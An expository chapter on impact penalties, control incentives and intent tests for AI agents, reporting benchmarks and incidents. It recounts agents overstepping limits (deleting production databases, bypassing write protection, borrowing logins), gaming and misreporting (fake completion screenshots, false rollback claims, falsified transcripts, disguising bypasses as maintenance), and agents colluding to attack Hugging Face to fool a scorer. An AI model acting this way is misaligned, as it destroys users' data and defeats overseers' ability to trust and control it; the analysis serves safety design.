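*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limitations of AUP. Nobody can calculate the best achievable value of thousands of goals in the world where language-model agents work, acting through text and software tools. The designer also has no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

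Their method keeps the form of the penalty but replaces each auxiliary goal with an overseer, such as a smaller language model, that scores every action the agent proposes. The penalty for action a is Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|, where q_i is an overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. After each step the method adjusts the weight:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α),

where ℓ_t is the harm observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level at one violation in every ten steps. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm falls to the target or below over time, provided that the default action is harmless and the overseers always score it differently from the alternatives.

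They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, played ten times for 100 steps, an unrestricted agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54. With a target rate of 10%, the agent had a violation rate of 10.9% and an average reward of 49. An agent that always chose the action with the fewest violations earned 35. They report that results were similarly close to the target in a programming test.

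The method gives the designer much finer control than AUP but requires more knowledge. AUP was meant to prevent side effects that nobody had thought to list, whereas the weight in this method rises only if the designer recognises harm when it happens. In the game, even the default action depended on a count of violations. Overman and Bayati also say that a guarantee about the long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

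### Why the agent gains from controlling the vase

Like the fine for trampling flowers, an impact penalty creates a control incentive, in this case on the vase. The agent will usually respond by stepping round the vase, but it also gains from any other way of keeping the vase close to its baseline, including restraining people who might want to move it.

Suppose a robot earns 10 for cleaning a living room and loses 8 if the chairs end up somewhere different from where they are in the baseline. If the room is clean, there is a 50% chance that the owner will invite friends, who will move the chairs but do no harm. If it is dirty, she will invite nobody. In an inaction baseline the room stays dirty and the chairs stay put, so cleaning has an expected score of 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. If the robot also locks the front door, a change that carries a penalty of 1, it keeps the friends out and scores 10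 − 1 = 9. The robot therefore locks the door.

The stepwise baseline helps if the robot cleans before it considers the lock. Friends might then come if it does nothing, so locking them out is penalised 4 for the chairs as well as 1 for the lock. But a robot that plans ahead can lock the door first. Nobody would visit the dirty room anyway, so the penalty is only 1. The robot then cleans behind the locked door, gets no penalty for the chairs and scores 9 again. The stepwise baseline removes the reason to reverse an effect that has already happened, but the robot can still gain by preventing people's reactions in advance.

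AUP may not penalise the lock heavily either. It measures what the agent can achieve, and Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty is small for changes the agent can easily reverse. A robot that holds the key can easily undo the lock, even though the owner can't.

The agent may also suppress changes that nobody causes. Armstrong considers an AI that should keep some quantity v, such as the number of widgets a factory makes, at an ordinary value of 15. If it pays the squared distance from 15, its expected cost is

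E[(v − 15)²] = Var(v) + (E[v] − 15)².

Even when the average is exactly 15, the agent gains by reducing the variance. Armstrong imagines it building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers and removing people who might disrupt production. Holding a quantity perfectly steady is unusual, so an agent with an ordinary target can still behave in unusual ways.

Whether this happens depends on how the designer handles chance. Suppose rain leaves a pond 12 or 18 centimetres deep with equal probability, and the agent could install a pump that keeps the depth at 15.

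- If the baseline is the average depth of 15, leaving the pond alone costs 9 and the pump costs nothing, so the agent installs it.
- If the baseline is the depth that the same rain would have produced without the agent, leaving the pond alone costs nothing and the pump costs 9.
- If the designer can only simulate the baseline with separate random rain, the real and simulated ponds differ by 6 centimetres half the time. Leaving the pond alone then costs 18 on average and the pump costs 9, so the agent again installs it.

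The second comparison, which Carey's impact incentive uses, is rarely available outside a simulator. Non-influence compares distributions instead, so over many occasions a pond left alone matches its baseline, but a pond held at 15 doesn't. For anything that varies naturally, matching the baseline distribution is a better target than holding a fixed value.

### Charging the agent only for its own effects

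The robot locked the door because it was penalised for what other people did. The designer could penalise it only for its own actions, excluding anything that follows from someone else's choice. The friends could then move the chairs without adding to the robot's penalty, so it would have no reason to keep them out.

But the robot would also incur no penalty if it bribed, threatened or persuaded a visitor to break a vase that was in its way. Exempting people's reactions from the penalty removes the agent's incentive to restrict people, but can give it an incentive to get them to do the damage. A compromise has to distinguish bribing someone from cleaning a room and so happening to prompt a party, and no measure of distance between states does that. Designers have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, as they must when they penalise shifts in users' preferences.

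In office software, the designer can avoid part of the problem by recording what the user has permitted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a test of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of permitted changes. A program replays the agent's successful changes, checks whether the task was completed and flags any change outside the list. The intended effect isn't penalised, unlike the omelette's broken eggs, and a colleague's changes don't count against the agent.

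Eleven language models attempted every task once, and 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. The rate depended heavily on the situation.

| Situation | Example request | Unauthorised change | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Forward Alice's email about a plan, when she sent two with the same subject | forwarding either one without asking | 38.8% |
| Related record | Reply to a customer about an outage | also commenting on the internal ticket | 11.0% |
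| Similar items | Reply to the latest request for a packet | replying to an older or look-alike email | 7.8% |
| Knock-on effects | Move a meeting that outside partners attend | sending them invitations nobody asked for | 6.5% |

Every model was instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous. A model's task completion rate was a poor indicator of how well it avoided side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both completed about 88% of tasks, but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs, respectively.

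Among runs that completed their task, 12.8% included such a change. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the ambiguous tasks had no goal and every run on them counted as complete. Without those tasks it is 4.1%, which is still a lot for an assistant that handles hundreds of requests a week. The test also measures whether a change was permitted, not how much harm it did, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket counts the same as a cancelled series of meetings.

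The agents had nothing obvious to gain from most of these changes, which makes them modern examples of the broken vase problem. But the list of permissions covers only the agent's own actions. If the user authorises an email and the agent words it so that a colleague cancels the meetings, the agent still passes the test.

A designer can also use such boundaries to block actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several systems that do this, including Progent, which grants each tool call only the access it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls that are hard to reverse. Unlike a penalty, such a block prevents the change without giving the agent a control incentive, just as the fence around the flowers does.

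Blocking works less well when a permitted action is harmful only in some circumstances. A second payment, for example, looks the same as the first. The same paper cites a finding that leading agents repeated a change in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. In one comparison, giving each request an identifier so that the tool could recognise repeats reduced the rate from 28% to 4%. This remedy changes the tool without changing the agent's objective.

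### When to demand non-influence

Non-influence is the right requirement for things that the task doesn't need to change and whose condition would be acceptable if the agent had never acted. Examples are the vase in the room, other people's files, and the machine next to the one under repair. The designer doesn't have to know why the agent might damage them. The safest way to enforce the requirement is to keep these things out of the agent's reach. If that isn't possible, the designer can penalise changes to them, as long as the agent has little power over the other people who might change them.

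Penalising change defeats its purpose when the baseline is itself bad. The vase on the belt will break unless the agent intervenes, and a patient may die unless a medical system changes the course of the disease. The designer then has to exempt the intended effect from the penalty or reward it enough to outweigh the penalty. With an inaction baseline, the reward alone isn't enough, because the agent can earn it and then let the patient relapse.

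Penalising change is also wrong for anything that people should remain free to change in response to the agent. The owner might rearrange her chairs because the agent has cleaned the room. If the agent is penalised for every such change, it does best when people don't respond to it at all.

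## Coding agents that damage data or alter their tests

The office assistants in the permissions test mostly made small mistakes, such as leaving an unwanted comment on a ticket. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a user's computers, so one unrequested change can do far more damage. The people who run the agent then have to work out which safety property failed. If the damage was a side effect, they need to protect whatever was damaged from the agent's side effects. If the agent gained from the change, they also need to address the incentive, or the agent may find another way to get the same gain.

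### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his production database, which held live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduced, and called it unacceptable. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, put the loss at more than 1,200 records. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state, but he recovered the data anyway.

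Qu and colleagues describe a similar accident in 2026 at a company called PocketOS. An agent running in the programming tool Cursor erased the production database during a migration. The backup was on the same storage volume, so the agent erased that too.

In both cases the agent was doing some other job, and nobody has shown that it had a use for the deletion. The deletions look like side effects, though the facts alone aren't enough to be sure.

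### Agents that go after their scorer

In the other kind of event, an agent interferes with whatever determines whether it has succeeded. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, keeps a catalogue of cases where agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) listed 44, of which 25 involved both overreach (knowingly going beyond the intended scope) and deception (taking steps to hide this). The catalogue doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, but Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. One agent presented a fake screenshot as evidence that it had finished. Another saw the correct answer by accident and widened its stated margin of error so that its own answer wouldn't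 look suspiciously exact.

The largest case is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

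METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so they did not need to steal them. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they wanted to fool that check.

### A test for intent

The two kinds of event differ roughly in whether the agent only foresees the effect or intends it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a way to calculate which is the case. An agent intends an effect if, had the effect been guaranteed anyway, some other plan would have been at least as good for the agent.

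Let a be the action the agent chose, O the variables it may have meant to affect, and REF(a) a set of other actions to compare with a. The condition is

E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, with O as it would be under a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ in REF(a). On the left is the utility the agent expected from its choice. On the right is the most it could have expected from an alternative if O had come out the same way regardless. Both expectations use the agent's own beliefs. O must also be minimal, which means that no smaller set of variables satisfies the inequality.

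Suppose an agent has to install a new version of an application, and success is worth 10 to it. Wiping the database and rebuilding everything always works but takes effort that subtracts 1, so this plan scores 9. A careful repair works 80% of the time and scores 8. The agent's objective has no term for customer records, so it wipes the database. If the records were going to be lost anyway, the scores would be the same and the agent would still wipe the database. It therefore didn't intend to destroy the records.

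But if the careful repair fails only because of some badly formatted old records, it would always work and score 10 without them. In that case, the agent did intend to destroy the records, as a means of installing the application.

Finally, suppose the agent has to make a program pass a test, again for a score of 10. An honest repair succeeds 30% of the time, so it scores 3 on average. Altering the test always produces a pass but takes effort worth 1, so it scores 9. If the test had been altered anyway, the honest attempt would have scored 10, more than the 9 from altering it, so the agent intended to alter the test.

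| Event | Chosen plan | Other plan | Other plan with the effect guaranteed | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records deleted, irrelevant to the task | 9 | 8 | 8 | no |
| Records deleted, and they were in the way | 9 | 8 | 10 | yes |
| Test altered | 9 | 3 | 10 | yes |

The first two rows describe the same loss. An operator who sees only an empty database can't tell which of them happened.

Minimality prevents side effects from being counted along with real goals. In the first row, if we guarantee both the deletion and a working installation, the careful repair scores 10 and the inequality holds. But the inequality also holds if we guarantee only the installation, so minimality excludes the deletion.

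An agent may also act for several reasons at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb and values the deaths of two people equally. He would still plant it if either one were certain to die anyway, so testing each death separately would imply that he intended neither. Their full definition therefore counts an effect as intended if it belongs to a larger minimal set that satisfies the inequality.

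Whether an effect counts as intended can depend on which alternatives go into REF(a). Suppose we compare the wipe in the second row only with doing nothing, which scores 0. Deleting the records doesn't install the application by itself, so doing nothing would still score 0 even if the records were deleted anyway, and the deletion no longer counts as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example in which someone saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin his shoes. If we compare this only with doing nothing, we miss that he intended to spare his shoes. They suggest including the action that society regards as moral, which for a coding agent would be the careful repair.

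*The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, applies the test to whole policies and particular outcomes. If the agent follows policy π, it intends the outcomes of the variables Y in a set of situations W when, for some alternative policy π̂,

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with Y fixed, in the situations W, as it would be under π],

and neither Y nor W could be smaller. This matters when a plan goes wrong. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who would otherwise certainly die, and the patient dies. The surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived, but it didn't intend the death. In the same way, an agent that tries to repair a damaged table and wipes it by mistake intended to change the table, but not to lose it.

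### How intent differs from a control incentive

We check for a control incentive by keeping the agent's policy fixed and asking what would happen if the variable had come out differently. To check for intent, we instead fix the variable at the value the agent gave it and ask whether another policy would then have done as well.

An agent can have a control incentive on something it damages unintentionally. The delivery robot that was fined 1 for trampling flowers had a control incentive on them, but it crossed the garden and scored 9. If the flowers had been certain to be trampled anyway, the road would have scored 8 − 1 = 7 and the robot would still have chosen the garden, so it didn't trample them intentionally.

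Intent can also exist without a control incentive, because intent depends on what the agent believes and the policy it actually follows, while a control incentive depends on every optimal policy in a correct model of the world. Suppose the agent with the failing program believes that an honest repair has only a 30% chance of working, so it alters the test on purpose. In fact, its repair would always work, without any penalty. The best policy is then to repair the program, and altering the test as well would add nothing, so there is no control incentive on the test.

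Something like this happened in the attack on Hugging Face. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were worried about, and that the agents could have successfully submitted their improperly obtained answers. If so, hiding evidence of how they got the answers couldn't raise their scores, and a correct diagram would have no path from that evidence to the score. The agents believed there was one and acted on that belief.

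Ward and colleagues prove that intent and control incentives have the same graphical test. An operator who applies the test to a graph of the real system may therefore clear an agent that would fail it on a graph of what the agent believes about the system.

### Trying the test on trained systems

Nobody can directly read what a neural network believes, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of the test, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes in its environment and gives up the alternative policy only for a strict gain.

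Their first example is CoinRun, a video game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. By the behavioural test, it was not running right to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, so it did intend to get the coin.

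They then tested GPT-4. They gave the model a prompt, added a statement that some outcome had already happened or was certain, and judged whether the meaning of its reply changed.

| Prompt | Outcome added | Change in the reply | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user fears a heart attack and asks about aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | GPT-4 stops urging an emergency call and discusses aspirin | It intended the user to get emergency help |
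| GPT-4 must get the user to say "banana" | The user says it | It stops hinting | It intended this |
| The same | The user says "apple" | It keeps hinting | It did not intend "apple" |
| Translate a French text about making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | It refuses instead of translating | It intended to teach the user |

In another version of the word game, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey". It first steered the user towards "monkey" and then changed its approach, as an agent with an intermediate goal should.

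The last row shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case it never intended to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, and the extra sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues do not rule out either explanation. The change meant to guarantee an outcome also gave the model new information, which is hard to avoid with language models.

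These demonstrations use individual prompts, so they don't establish how reliable the test is. They also don't cover every combination of outcomes. The full definition requires checking them all, which Ward and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

### Counting unrequested changes

Counting what agents change is easier than finding out why they changed it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) treats an outcome as unintended by the user if, among other things, the user didn't explicitly ask for it and a careful agent could have finished the task without it. Deleting generated temporary files may be part of the task, but deleting someone's unrelated files from the same folder isn't. The definition depends little on the agent's reasons, so it covers both accidental and deliberate damage.

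Qu and colleagues built 500 harmless tasks, each with a way to overstep, and ran four coding products on them about 7,500 times in total. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four products deleted that file.

The rate of overstepping depended heavily on the software around the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for the other three products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

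The wording of the prompt also affected how often agents overstepped. On a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped 17.1% of the time when the prompt didn't spell out what the user had authorised, and never when it did. The effect fell to 2.6 percentage points in the main benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied. All these rates may be somewhat high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were acceptable. These misjudged runs all came from one type of scenario.

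*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. On system tasks, they left behind unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs, though a stray draft file is usually just a nuisance.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three newer models: Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had another model play the user from there.

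| Situation | Unrequested action | Runs in 100, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Editing files | 6 to 31 |
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is within reach | Using the colleague's | 1 to 6 |
| A file needed for the task is write-protected | Getting round the protection | 87 to 94 |
| The same, with a written rule against it | Getting round the protection | 0, 0 and 13 |

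Most of this was mild. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means the agent did nothing excessive, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53. The figure for borrowed logins may be too low because some agents never came across the colleague's login.

### What behaviour reveals about motive

Removing a file's write protection reveals little about an agent's motive. The agent may take the protection for a mistake in the settings, or may understand that someone put it there on purpose. Lim and Neo added the written rule to distinguish these explanations. Two models then completely stopped bypassing the protection, which is consistent with their having misread the situation. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 runs. In one, it acknowledged the rule and reasoned that it had to "work around it". In another, it broke the rule, then reread it and left the file alone. The same model can evidently act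 from misunderstanding, habit or disregard in different runs.

An agent's explanations after the fact are worse evidence. When Lemkin asked the Replit agent why it had deleted his database, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reported. It also rated the deletion 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce the kind of explanation people write after one. The agent's false statement about the rollback is just as ambiguous. Lemkin thought that the agent had either made it up or didn't know about the recovery options.

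Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is more useful than reasoning it writes afterward, because it can shape the action, but it can still mislead. Lim and Neo describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Terra found that a file was deliberately protected, removed the protection, and presented each step as routine maintenance, so a user reading the log would have taken the work for a repair.

For its account of the Hugging Face attack, METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. That is unusually good evidence, but agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the material. The simplest theory of motive, that each agent wanted a high score for itself, doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some joined experiments that put their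 own tasks at risk in order to gather information for the other agents.

Investigators can rerun the agent under changed conditions, for example with a copy of the database that is already empty. If the agent still wipes it, deleting the records probably wasn't its goal. If it skips that step and continues the installation, the records were probably in its way. One rerun proves little, because the same model can act differently each time, and an agent may behave better if it suspects a test. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

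### Which property each kind of event calls for

Operators need the agent to have no influence on the database beyond the changes the user authorised, so that the rest of the data ends up as it would have without the agent. Removing a control incentive wouldn't have prevented the deletion if it was a side effect, and the operators may never learn whether it was. Denying the agent permission to delete the data works in either case.

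Replit's remedies took this approach. Masad announced that the company would separate its development and production databases, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes do not depend on the agent having an incentive to preserve customers' records, whereas an impact penalty would.

A permission protects the data only if the agent can't get past it. In the write-protection runs the agent usually could, and when there was no written rule, the protection stopped only 6 to 13 runs in 100. An agent that gains from deleting records also gains from removing whatever stops it, so the permission has to be enforced by a system that the agent's account can't alter.

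Backups provide a weaker form of non-influence, because they can restore a database by the day after an agent deletes it but can't prevent the deletion. Suppose an agent deletes a database once in 1,000 jobs and a separate backup fails once in 100 restorations. If the two are independent, the company permanently loses its data once in 100,000 jobs. If one command erases both the database and the backup, as at PocketOS, the company loses its data once in 1,000 jobs. Even a good backup lacks whatever customers entered since the last copy, and it can't undo a sent email or a leaked password.

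Tests need more protection, because an agent trying to pass them has a reason to keep looking for ways around each obstacle. The designer has to remove the control incentive. One way is to calculate the score from a copy of the tests that the agent can't reach, so that altering the local copy doesn't affect the score. The user can then still ask the agent to update the local tests, which strict non-influence would forbid.

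The agents that attacked Hugging Face show why this may not be enough. They worked hard to defeat a check that didn't exist, so a designer also has to consider what agents believe about the scorer. Telling them the truth would have removed the reason for the attack, but it would also have told them that they could cheat without the attack. A model may also have learned in training to target scorers in general, and might then continue even when it has nothing to gain, just as other trained models have departed from their objectives.

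The impossible tasks increased the incentive to tamper. If honest work will certainly score 0, even a 5% chance of scoring 10 by tampering gives an expected score of 0.5, and an agent will tamper unless the effort outweighs that gain. A designer could give 2 points for correctly reporting that a task can't be done. That would remove the incentive to tamper, but only if the scorer can recognise false reports. Otherwise agents will learn to call difficult tasks impossible.
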